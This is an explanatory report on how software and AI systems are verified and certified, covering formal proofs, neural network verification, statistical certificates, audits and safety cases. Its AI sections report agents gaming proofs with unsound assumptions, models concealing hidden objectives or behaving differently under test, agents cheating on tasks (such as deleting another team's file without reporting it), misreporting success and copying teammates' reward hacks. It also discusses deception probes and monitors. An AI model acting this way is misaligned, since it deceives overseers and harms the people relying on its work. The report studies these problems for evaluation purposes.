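Every proof relies on some trusted base. For SymCrypt, it includes the Rust compiler, the translation into Lean, written models of certain processor instructions, and Lean's proof checker. The checker is a few thousand lines long so that experts can examine it closely, but it can still have bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024) noted that some bugs that let false proofs through had entered the checker during work on Lean 4, the current version.

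In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits reported a bug that made Lean accept a few lines of nonsense as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians over 350 years to prove. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean can evaluate an expression either by following its logical definition or by running compiled code. For one text-handling function, the two methods gave different answers on an extreme input. Using both answers in one proof produces a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

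The bug was outside Lean's core checker. The trick needed an option that lets a proof rely on compiled code, and Lean lists this reliance when a user asks for a theorem's assumptions. Lean's developers fixed the more urgent part in about three hours and the rest within five days. Ho and colleagues list the same option among the things they trust, so the bug was relevant to real software.

Researchers had found worse problems in the core checker in July and August. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Days later, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The checker accepted it only because of another bug. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes the disproof as AI-assisted. OpenAI's internal models then helped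 find more bugs.

Checking each proof with a second program that different people wrote is usually an effective defence, but it can fail. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that Kumar built a false proof that passed both Lean's checker and an independent one, nanoda, by exploiting an unrelated bug in each. *Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes a later case in which both checkers accepted a false proof, although the developers believe that another independent checker would have rejected it.

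All of these false proofs took deliberate effort, so they give little reason to doubt proofs by people who want to know whether their code works. A certifier has more reason for doubt, because a maker who wants a mark has a motive to cheat. AI agents can also take shortcuts without being asked. Ho and colleagues found that models still try to "cheat" by adding unsound assumptions or proving something weaker than the goal. It seems sensible for a certifier to run several checkers and read the list of assumptions.

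### What proofs cost now

At the end of 2025, Kleppmann expected AI to make formal verification vastly cheaper (*Prediction*, 2025). AI has already done so for some kinds of software. SymCrypt's verified components now have 16,680 lines of Rust, almost twice as much code as seL4, and AI agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof for them. Proving one difficult part of ML-KEM initially took the team about six months. By September 2026, an agent could formalise, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review.

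Ho and colleagues estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of code. If a person-year costs $100,000, seL4's 20 person-years come to about $230 per line. This comparison somewhat favors AI, because the seL4 figure includes building tools, while the SymCrypt figure covers only writing the proofs. Ho and colleagues decline to calculate a productivity gain because their tools improved at the same time as the models. Still, these complications seem unlikely to explain most of the difference. Model improvements alone are also still lowering the cost. On seven hard proofs, Anthropic's Opus 5 was about 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and cost 2.5 times less.

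Other projects report similar savings. According to the Lean slides, a proof about a safety check in Move, a language for financial contracts, took 27 working days with Claude's help instead of an estimated five to six months. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that AI agents at GitHub proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases with almost no human labour, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems is a poor guide to how much of the software they cover, but the bugs show that the work was useful. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used two specialised AI systems to prove theorems about cryptographic code already in production.

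The largest project so far dates from October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs by Claude of security properties in 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives their total length, which is about 900 times that of the original seL4 proof. The proofs concern compiled machine code, so they need not assume that the compiler is correct. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out memory errors for inputs of up to 64 megabytes, and that Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

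However, this machine code was for RISC-V processors, and most phones and computers use other types, so the proof does not cover the compiled program on a typical laptop. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code also produces proofs about compiled code, according to TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026).

Proofs that take less work to produce could also help with updates. After a change to the code, statistical testing may have to start over, but a computer can recheck the old proof, and an AI can often repair it if it no longer works. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes agents making such repairs. Engineers can also learn from a broken proof that an update has introduced a fault. Proof therefore suits products that change every month better than a one-off inspection does, as long as someone runs the check on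 each release.

### Specifications as the new bottleneck

Even if AI can write the proofs, people still have to make sure that the theorems are the right ones. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their firm sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but Ho and colleagues describe the same shift at Microsoft.

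The amount to review can be small. SymCrypt's core specifications, including the models of processor instructions, have 2,827 lines, against about 125,000 lines of proof. Reviewers need to read the specifications and the main theorem statements, but not the proofs, because Lean checks those. The specifications follow the published standards almost line by line, which makes them easier to compare. Microsoft can also run the specifications as programs on official test examples. Such a test would very probably have caught the missing step in libcrux, since that specification gave a different result from the standard on nearly every input.

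For some properties, specifications take almost no work to write. Anthropic's project automatically converted existing tests into specifications, which works because "no memory errors" means the same thing in every program. Another shortcut, which de Moura suggests, is to write a slow program that is obviously correct and then prove that the fast version always gives the same results. Amazon does something similar for Cedar, its software for deciding who may access what, but partly with tests. Its engineers prove theorems about a simple model and, de Moura reports in *Lean*, compare it with the production code on about 100 million random inputs every night. Those tests are good evidence that the two agree, but the proofs still cover only the model.

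The bottleneck is worse for products without a public standard. A camera maker could prove that its software has no memory errors and still ship a camera that shows its video to the wrong person. AI can't prove that the camera won't do this until somebody defines who is allowed to watch, and whether that includes a support technician or a former partner who still has the password. Kleppmann thinks AI could help translate such requirements into formal language, and that the risk of losing subtleties is manageable. That may be so, but choosing the requirements isn't a technical decision, and de Moura accepts that specifications for products such as medical devices and voting systems encode values as well as logic.

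Buyers will therefore find it hard to compare products by their proofs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. The phrase would cover both lean-zip's copying theorem and SymCrypt's line-by-line match with a standard.

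## Why trained AI models are harder to verify than written programs

The SymCrypt proofs check code against a public standard that specifies what the code must do. A trained AI model usually has no such standard, and nobody wrote its behaviour as code.

Most current models are neural networks. A network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero, and repeats this through many layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit many examples. The program that runs the network can be short, and engineers could prove that it multiplies correctly. But the same proof would hold for a helpful model and a dangerous one, because they differ in their weights. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) explains that the behaviour comes from millions of interacting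 parameters rather than explicit rules. An inspector therefore can't open the file and find, for example, the line that defines a pedestrian.

It is also unclear what the inspector should check, because "harmless" and "honest" have no agreed specification. Suppose someone asks a model which household cleaners produce poisonous gas when mixed. The answer could help a parent prevent an accident or help a poisoner, so whether it is "harmless" depends on who is asking. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, argue that safety requirements depend on the user, the task and the surroundings, and that no training procedure can list all of these in advance. "Honest" could mean that a model's statements are true, or that they match what the model internally treats as true. A model that sincerely repeats a common misconception is honest only in the second sense. Sifakis complains that public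 bodies nevertheless publish requirements of this kind, often without methods for checking them.

Even a label that sounds easier to check can mislead. Amo Alonso and Pavone cite a 2024 study of legal research tools that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, including in products advertised as "hallucination-free".

### What verifiers can prove about a network

Some narrower claims are exact enough to prove. The most common is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. For example, a network that labels a photo "stop sign" is robust on that photo if "stop sign" keeps the highest score for every picture made by changing each pixel value by at most some amount ε. There are too many of these pictures to test them all. A small colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if each could only stay the same or move one step up or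 down, the number of possible pictures would have more than 70,000 digits.

Verification tools calculate limits on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. For example, a network might have one input, x, between −1 and 1. Neuron a outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Neuron b outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network's output is 1.5 − a − b, and the tool has to check the claim that this never falls below zero.

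Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so a simple calculation gives a lower bound on the score of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low to prove the claim, but a and b are never both above zero, so the tool can find a better one by splitting the problem in two. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and the score is at least 0.5. If x is zero or less, a is 0 and the score is again at least 0.5. The claim therefore holds for every x in the range, including values that nobody tested.

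Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases a verifier must check. With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method quickly settles the question for every network, though nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. The result is about the hardest cases, and Katz and colleagues themselves verified safety properties of 300-neuron networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, put the limit for this kind of exact verification at a few thousand neurons.

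Newer tools attempt much larger networks by using graphics processors to calculate better limits and splitting only where they must. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between these tools. Its problems include VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and a vision transformer, which uses the same general design as language models. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, entered every category. Tools still may not be able to answer every question about a network of that size, because the difficulty also depends on the width of the input range. The largest language models also have thousands of times as many weights as VGG16.

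A verdict from one of these tools is weaker evidence than a proof checked in Lean. The organisers usually don't know the right answers. They accept a claim that a property fails only if the tool supplies a working counterexample, but they accept a claim that it holds unless another tool refutes it. To discourage guessing, they deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one.

Rounding causes further trouble because many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round. In earlier years the organisers allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's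 proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that verdicts on borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network. A certificate for a network should therefore name that software, which plays a similar role to the trusted base in a program's proof.

A robust network may also be useless. One that labels every picture "stop sign" is perfectly robust.

### An incompleteness theorem with few consequences

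Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. Hasan measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

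Hasan combines a system's input, its output and the policy it should follow into one string, x. Hasan then proves that for any sound proof system, once n is large enough, the proof system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n".

Suppose a proof system could prove statements of the form "no program shorter than n can print the string x" for arbitrarily large n. Then a program could search through all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, and print its x. This program needs to contain only the rules of the proof system and the number n, which takes roughly log n digits to write down. For large n, the program is therefore much shorter than n. But it prints a string that, according to the proof, no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

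This argument works, but it has little to do with the policy. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a proof system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds a certain threshold. It therefore also cannot prove that a string both exceeds that threshold and complies with the policy.

Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity, but this does not follow. Suppose a rule says that a car's planned speed must not exceed 50 km/h. However complex the camera data are, a verifier can certify every compliant case by comparing the planned speed with 50 km/h. It could not prove that the camera data are complex, but it does not need to prove this to certify the case.

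Hasan suggests attaching a proof of compliance to each output as a remedy. If every compliant output had a proof that a fixed checker accepted, that checker would be the verifier that Hasan says cannot exist. Attaching proofs may still be a good idea, but the theorem is no reason for regulators to think that any particular system is impossible to verify.

### A certificate that states a failure rate

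In April 2026 Levy and Perl proposed a certificate based on statistics instead of proof. A regulator sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations, ε, that the system must handle. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, since both reflect how much risk society will accept. The developer then estimates the system's failure rate, without needing to examine its weights, and the system passes if the upper limit on that rate is no higher than δ.

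For a network that classifies images, the estimate works as follows:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, and make many random variations of it within the permitted range.
2. For each variation, record the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check that these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), transforming them first if necessary.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would cross the failure threshold.

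The developer repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

Levy and Perl's example is an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They borrow aviation's target of at most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor, weighting each condition's failure probability by how often the condition occurs. If noise is always present, glare occurs 5% of the time and scratches 1%, the regulator could allow failure probabilities of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for noise, 8 × 10⁻⁹ for glare and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for scratches. Weighted by frequency, these add up to 10⁻⁹. This is a useful way to turn a vague safety goal into separate engineering targets.

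But the example is purely theoretical, and its numbers look impractical. Levy and Perl propose calculating the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the chance that an average of n results understates the true rate by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). For a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, n must be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73,000 years at a million images per second. The 3/n rule, in its 99% version, would need only 4.6 billion tests without a failure, but somebody would still have to collect billions of images that represent real driving. The target is also per hour, while the method estimates a probability per image, so the regulator has to decide how many missed images amount to a failure to brake.

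The bell curve is another weak point. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to about six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of a few thousand variations will contain almost nothing that far out, so the method extrapolates from common results to extremely rare ones. Levy and Perl report that on the small ACAS Xu networks, the method came within 1% of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. That accuracy is little evidence that the method can estimate such tiny probabilities. In a test on a language model, the estimate was 94.44% and the true value 94.61%, a difference of 0.17 percentage points, which is 1.7 million times the braking target of 10⁻⁹.

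The method also starts only from images that the network already gets right. A network that misses one in ten pedestrians in clear weather could still pass, because the certificate would cover only the other nine.

The certificate also does not cover inputs outside the chosen range. If the range leaves out heavy snow, the certificate places no limit on the failure rate in heavy snow. Levy and Perl want a separate monitor to detect such conditions and trigger a safe manoeuvre, but this requires separate evidence that the monitor will detect the snow. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks either, because the variations are random. If the scores don't follow a bell curve, the developer may narrow the range until they do, and buyers are unlikely to notice what the narrower certificate leaves out.

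For language models, even choosing the range of inputs to check is hard, because nobody can list every way of wording a request. Levy and Perl cite findings that small changes in a prompt's formatting made leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

Still, the proposal requires a regulator to publicly state an acceptable failure rate, and it lets outsiders repeat the test after each update. Both would improve on a certificate with no number, even if the acceptable rate has to be much less strict than 10⁻⁹.

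### Behavioural tests and hidden objectives

Testers can measure a failure rate only if they can recognise a failure. Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026) that testers cannot do this for some safety claims. Behavioural tests examine only what a model outputs or does. They can show that a model has a capability, because the model only has to demonstrate it. They can also put bounds on how biased a model is, for example by comparing its verdicts on job applications that are identical except for the name. But Seth and Sankarapu say these tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

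Seth and Sankarapu are right that behavioural tests cannot verify the absence of a hidden objective, but passing a test can still be evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how well a model can conceal its objective. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would always pass their test, the probability stays at 10% after a pass. If it would give itself away half the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 5%. But nobody knows how often a model with a hidden objective would give itself away, and models may act differently when they recognise a test. Repeating similar tests may not help much either, since a model that conceals its objective in one will probably do so in the next.

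They also answer several objections, including that regulators of aircraft and medical devices already accept evidence that is only probabilistic. They reply that engineers understand fairly well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products operate in. This reply is good for a wing but weaker for flight software, whose rare faults are also hard to foresee. But flight software isn't a good precedent for relying on behavioural tests, because DO-178B relies on development procedures instead.

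Another objection is that developers can limit the damage a model could do, whatever its objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such limits are useful but say they don't address the model itself, which some laws cover. For many buyers, though, it may be more important to know what the limits prevent. "This agent cannot send money without a person's approval" is mostly a claim about the ordinary software around the model, so engineers could specify it exactly and perhaps prove it. The person could still approve a payment that the agent has misdescribed.

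### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for hidden objectives in a model's internal activity. They can train a linear probe, a simple formula that uses this activity to predict something, such as whether an answer is deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

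These figures are less reassuring when deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches at least 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one alarm in a hundred is correct. That may be good enough to select answers for human review, but not to judge the model. Researchers also need known examples of deception to train and test a probe, and a real hidden objective might look different inside the model from those examples.

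The other evidence on tools for studying a model's internals is mixed. In a blind exercise, teams with such tools were much better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team that had no access to the data, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into understandable parts, have done worse than simple probes on several practical tasks.

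Seth and Sankarapu concede that internal evidence could also give false confidence, because a repeatable result can still measure the wrong thing. They would therefore combine a probe with two other checks: disabling parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and comparing the model before and after its safety training. They think outside evaluators could already do some of this in secure hardware for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones. As of December 2026, internal evidence is useful as an additional check but too unreliable to support a claim that a model has no hidden objective.

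### What a measured cheating rate can say

A rating can avoid this problem by describing only how a model behaved in particular tests. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Among other things, it measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, reported as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

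Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. This definition of cheating is concrete enough for buyers to judge whether the behaviour matters to them, which is hard to do with a term like "honest".

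The scores can separate good models from bad ones but can't rank the good ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to Astra's or to Neon's. It is clearly better than xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, or Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%. The average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. It would be excellent for most buyers but terrible for one whose work resembles that scenario. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so buyers can check for this.

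The rate also depends on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. But four models cheated more under anti-cheating instructions. A buyer whose instructions differ from Gray Swan's may therefore see a different rate.

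Working in a group can change the rate of cheating even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if they saw that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. A company that runs agents in teams could therefore see far more cheating than a score from agents working alone would suggest.

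Records of real use avoid some of these problems. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. This figure is closer to what a buyer wants to know than Gray Swan's figures, but it isn't directly comparable with them because it covers a different behaviour and a different mix of models and tasks.

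Evaluators will also miss some cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute also warns that the consequences could get worse even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may cheat in more harmful and harder-to-detect ways. A buyer therefore can't assume that a new model is as safe as the one it replaces just because both have the same cheating rate.

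## How evaluators reach a verdict and keep it valid

Certifiers issue a certificate only when they decide that there is enough evidence from tests and proofs. They judge this in different ways, so a certified firewall, an approved flight computer and a cloud company with a clean audit report have passed quite different examinations. Each verdict applies to the software as it was when evaluated, and most software soon changes.

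### Common Criteria step by step

The maker of a firewall starts by writing a security target, which lists the parts of the product that the laboratory will evaluate, the threats those parts must resist, and the conditions that evaluators may take for granted. For example, the maker could include the packet filter and the administrator's login but leave out the website for managing the firewall remotely. It could also assume that the firewall stands in a locked room and that its administrators are honest. An attack through the website, or by a bribed administrator, would then not affect the verdict. A protection profile, if the maker uses one, limits these choices.

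The maker then chooses functional requirements from the standard's catalogue, such as locking an account after several wrong passwords. It also picks an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which determines how much evidence it must supply. At EAL1, evaluators mostly test the product from the outside. At EAL4 they also study its design and part of its source code, and at EAL7 the maker must supply a mathematical account of the design. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) point out in *sec-certs* that the highest levels require formal verification of the specification but not of the code, so even a product certified at EAL7 may lack the kind of proof that SymCrypt has.

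The laboratory checks that the target is complete and consistent, reads the maker's documents, repeats some of the maker's tests and runs its own. It also looks for ways to break the product, and scores each possible attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. The product passes if every attack that works is harder than a set threshold, so a laboratory can know of a working attack and still pass the product.

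The European Commission (2025) ties the two EUCC levels to the five grades of this search for attacks. Grades 1 and 2 count as "substantial" and grades 3 to 5 as "high". The mark on the product shows both the level and the grade.

Finally, the certification body checks that the laboratory's report fits the evidence and that the laboratory applied the standard's methods correctly. If satisfied, it issues the certificate with a public report. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made the published documents more useful to buyers. ENISA must now publish the security target as well, and the report must describe any threats relevant to potential users that the product does not counter. A careful buyer of the firewall could then find out from these documents that nobody had evaluated the website.

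All this takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Janovsky and colleagues.

### The certified Windows 2000

Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that the certificate confirmed how inadequate Windows security was. His paper *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* explains that Microsoft had used a protection profile that assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". The profile covers accidental or casual attempts to breach security, but not determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people. Shapiro took this to mean that customers should not connect the system to the internet, use it for email, or install software from anyone they didn't completely trust, although many had bought Windows to do these things.

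A high assurance level could not make up for this, because the level only indicates confidence that the product meets its requirements. Shapiro imagines a customer who needs a program that paints the screen black. A program that very reliably paints the screen red could be certified at EAL4 and still be useless to that customer.

Shapiro overstates the case against EAL4 by claiming in the essay that evaluators at this level need not examine the software at all. The standard at the time required them to examine part of the source code and test for vulnerabilities. Shapiro (2002) gave a fairer account in an email to a cryptography mailing list, explaining that EAL4 evaluators study the design documents and check whether they address the requirements, which EAL3 evaluators don't do. Shapiro's argument about scope still holds, because a more thorough evaluation against the same profile would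 only have given more confidence that Windows met a weak set of requirements.

Microsoft had some excuses. Shapiro accepted that no more complete standard profile for operating systems existed, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better in this respect. Microsoft also published guides to the evaluated configuration, including one for ordinary users, as its *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* describes. Jarvis (2004) replied in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that people often overstate what an assurance level means, and that protection profiles are optional and take a lot of work to write. That is a reasonable defence of the standard, but it also supports Shapiro's advice to read the requirements before the level.

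### Aircraft software

Rushby (2006) points out in *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?* that the US aviation regulator certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It therefore approves flight software as part of a particular aircraft, for the job the software does there. This avoids the problem with Windows, whose certificate assumed conditions unlike those of actual use.

Engineers first work out what would happen if the software failed. Rushby shows where aviation's usual target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour comes from. Suppose all aircraft of one type will fly 10 million hours in total, and each has 10 subsystems with 10 possible catastrophic failures each. To expect no more than one catastrophe in that time, each of the 100 possible failures can happen at most once in a billion hours.

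Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing, so the current guidelines, DO-178C, set objectives for how developers build and check the software. They replaced DO-178B in 2011. Their levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. For 30 of the level A objectives, the person who checks the work must be independent of the person who did it.

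Many objectives concern traceability, meaning that engineers can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back again. Tracing reveals untested requirements, as well as code that matches no requirement and so may do something nobody asked for. Rushby is sceptical of most process rules but defends traceability. Without it, a certifier couldn't be sure that the tests were for this version of the code, or that they came from the right requirements.

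Developers also have to show how thoroughly their tests exercised the code. For example, an alarm might be meant to sound if the landing gear is up and either the aircraft is low or its flaps are set for landing. If the programmer mistakenly writes "and" instead of "or", the alarm sounds only when all three conditions hold.

| Gear up | Aircraft low | Flaps set for landing | Correct result | Faulty program |
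|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
| No | Yes | Yes | Silence | Silence |
| Yes | No | Yes | Alarm | Silence |
| Yes | Yes | No | Alarm | Silence |

At level B, the tests must make each decision in the code come out both ways. The top two rows are enough for that, and the faulty program passes both. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which for this program requires all four rows. The last two reveal the mistake. This rule, known as modified condition/decision coverage, requires far fewer tests than trying every combination. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but as few as 11 tests can satisfy the rule.

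Tests, however thorough, can only compare the code with its requirements. Rushby describes a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in February 2005. Two computers monitored the fuel system, and the aircraft gave control to whichever seemed healthier. Both had faults, and the one it chose could not send data. The backup systems did not take over because the computers had not both reported complete failure. The rules for choosing a computer seem to have been wrong, and tests based on those rules would have passed.

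### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Engineers first work out how much protection is needed. If the pressure in a reactor becomes dangerous once in 10 years, and the operator will accept an explosion at most once in 20,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in 2,000 demands. The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that act rarely, SIL 1 covers targets from one failure in 100 demands to one in 10, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The reactor needs SIL 3, which covers one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

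By the 3/n rule, 6,000 representative tests without a failure would support the reactor's target with 95% confidence. But a SIL 3 certificate for software doesn't normally mean that anyone ran such tests. Engineers calculate failure rates for hardware that wears out. For software, the standard instead recommends development and checking techniques that become more demanding at each higher level. Using these techniques doesn't show that the software fails less often than once in 1,000 demands.

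The SIL applies to the whole safety function, including the pressure sensor and the valve. A controller with a SIL 3 certificate can't prevent an explosion if the valve sticks.

### Audits of organisations

Companies that store other people's data often advertise a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion and not a certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report has to cover security, and the company can choose to have it also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of its processing.

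The company describes its system and the controls it uses to meet the criteria, such as cancelling the accounts of departing employees within 24 hours. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks whether the controls were suitable and in place on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. The auditor might choose 25 people who left during the period and look up when the company cancelled each account.

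A random sample of 25 cases usually detects frequent lapses but often misses rare ones. If the company was late removing access for one departing employee in ten, the sample would include no late cases only about 7% of the time. If it was late for one in fifty, the sample would miss the problem 60% of the time, even though a single forgotten account may be enough for an attacker to get in.

A Type 2 report is useful evidence that a company does what it promised but, like an ISO 27001 badge, only weak evidence about its software. Much as with a security target, the company decides which of its systems the report covers. The auditor may list failures and still give a favourable opinion if other controls make up for them, so customers need to read the report. Most people can't, because companies usually share it only with customers and business partners who agree to keep it confidential.

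### Standard methods or a safety case

Common Criteria, DO-178C and IEC 61508 rely heavily on prescribed work. The developer does this work and submits the results, on the assumption that it makes the product secure or safe enough. In a safety case, the developer instead argues explicitly that the product is safe, by stating its claims, giving its evidence, and explaining why the evidence supports the claims. Independent assessors then look for weaknesses in the argument. Rushby lists shipping and air traffic control among the industries that use safety cases.

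The maker of a hospital drug pump could claim that its software will not cause an overdose. It might support this with doctors' advice on the maximum safe dose, a proof that the code never exceeds that dose, and tests of a separate circuit that stops the motor. An assessor could ask what happens if a nurse enters the wrong concentration of the drug. The pump could then deliver too much of the drug even though the dose its software calculated was within the limit, and none of the evidence covers this error. A checklist would reveal the gap only if its writers had thought of the same mistake.

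Rushby favours safety cases but accepts that prescribed methods work well in fields that are stable or change slowly. Committees can add lessons from accidents to the next edition of a standard, so each new developer benefits from decades of experience. Prescribed methods also make it easier to compare products and to predict what a certifier will want, which helps small companies. They are less suitable when the problems or the technology are new, because nobody yet knows which methods work.

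Standards can also preserve practices that achieve little. Participants in the National Research Council workshop complained that some standards require enormous documents that hardly affect dependability, or require trivial measurements. Rushby found no evidence that many required coding rules and design practices work, and some evidence against them. In Rushby's summary, developers who can't show how well they have done offer evidence of their effort instead.

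But safety cases can fail badly too. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Anyone who sets out to argue that a product is safe has a reason to overlook evidence that it isn't. Assessors can correct for this only if they have the skill and time to build the opposing argument.

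Rushby's solution is to keep the explicit argument but rely as far as possible on evidence that others can repeat, such as proofs and statistically valid tests. This seems the best choice for new kinds of product. In an older field, a certifier could keep the standard methods and ask the maker to explain why those methods are enough for its product.

### When the certified software changes

Applicants for an EUCC certificate promise that the products they sell as certified are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated. A security patch breaks that match, even if it makes the product safer. The customer can then run either a certified version with a known vulnerability or an uncertified patched version. Installing the patch is usually better, since attackers may already be exploiting the vulnerability, but a contract that requires certified software can make this difficult.

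Even unchanged software can become unsafe in a new setting. The Ariane 5 rocket used a navigation system that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket's higher horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to handle, and the backup unit failed, followed by the main one. The flight control system then treated an error message as flight data, and the rocket was lost. Rushby blames engineers' failure to record the speed that the software assumed. Certification reports therefore list such assumptions, but somebody has to check them whenever the product moves to a new environment.

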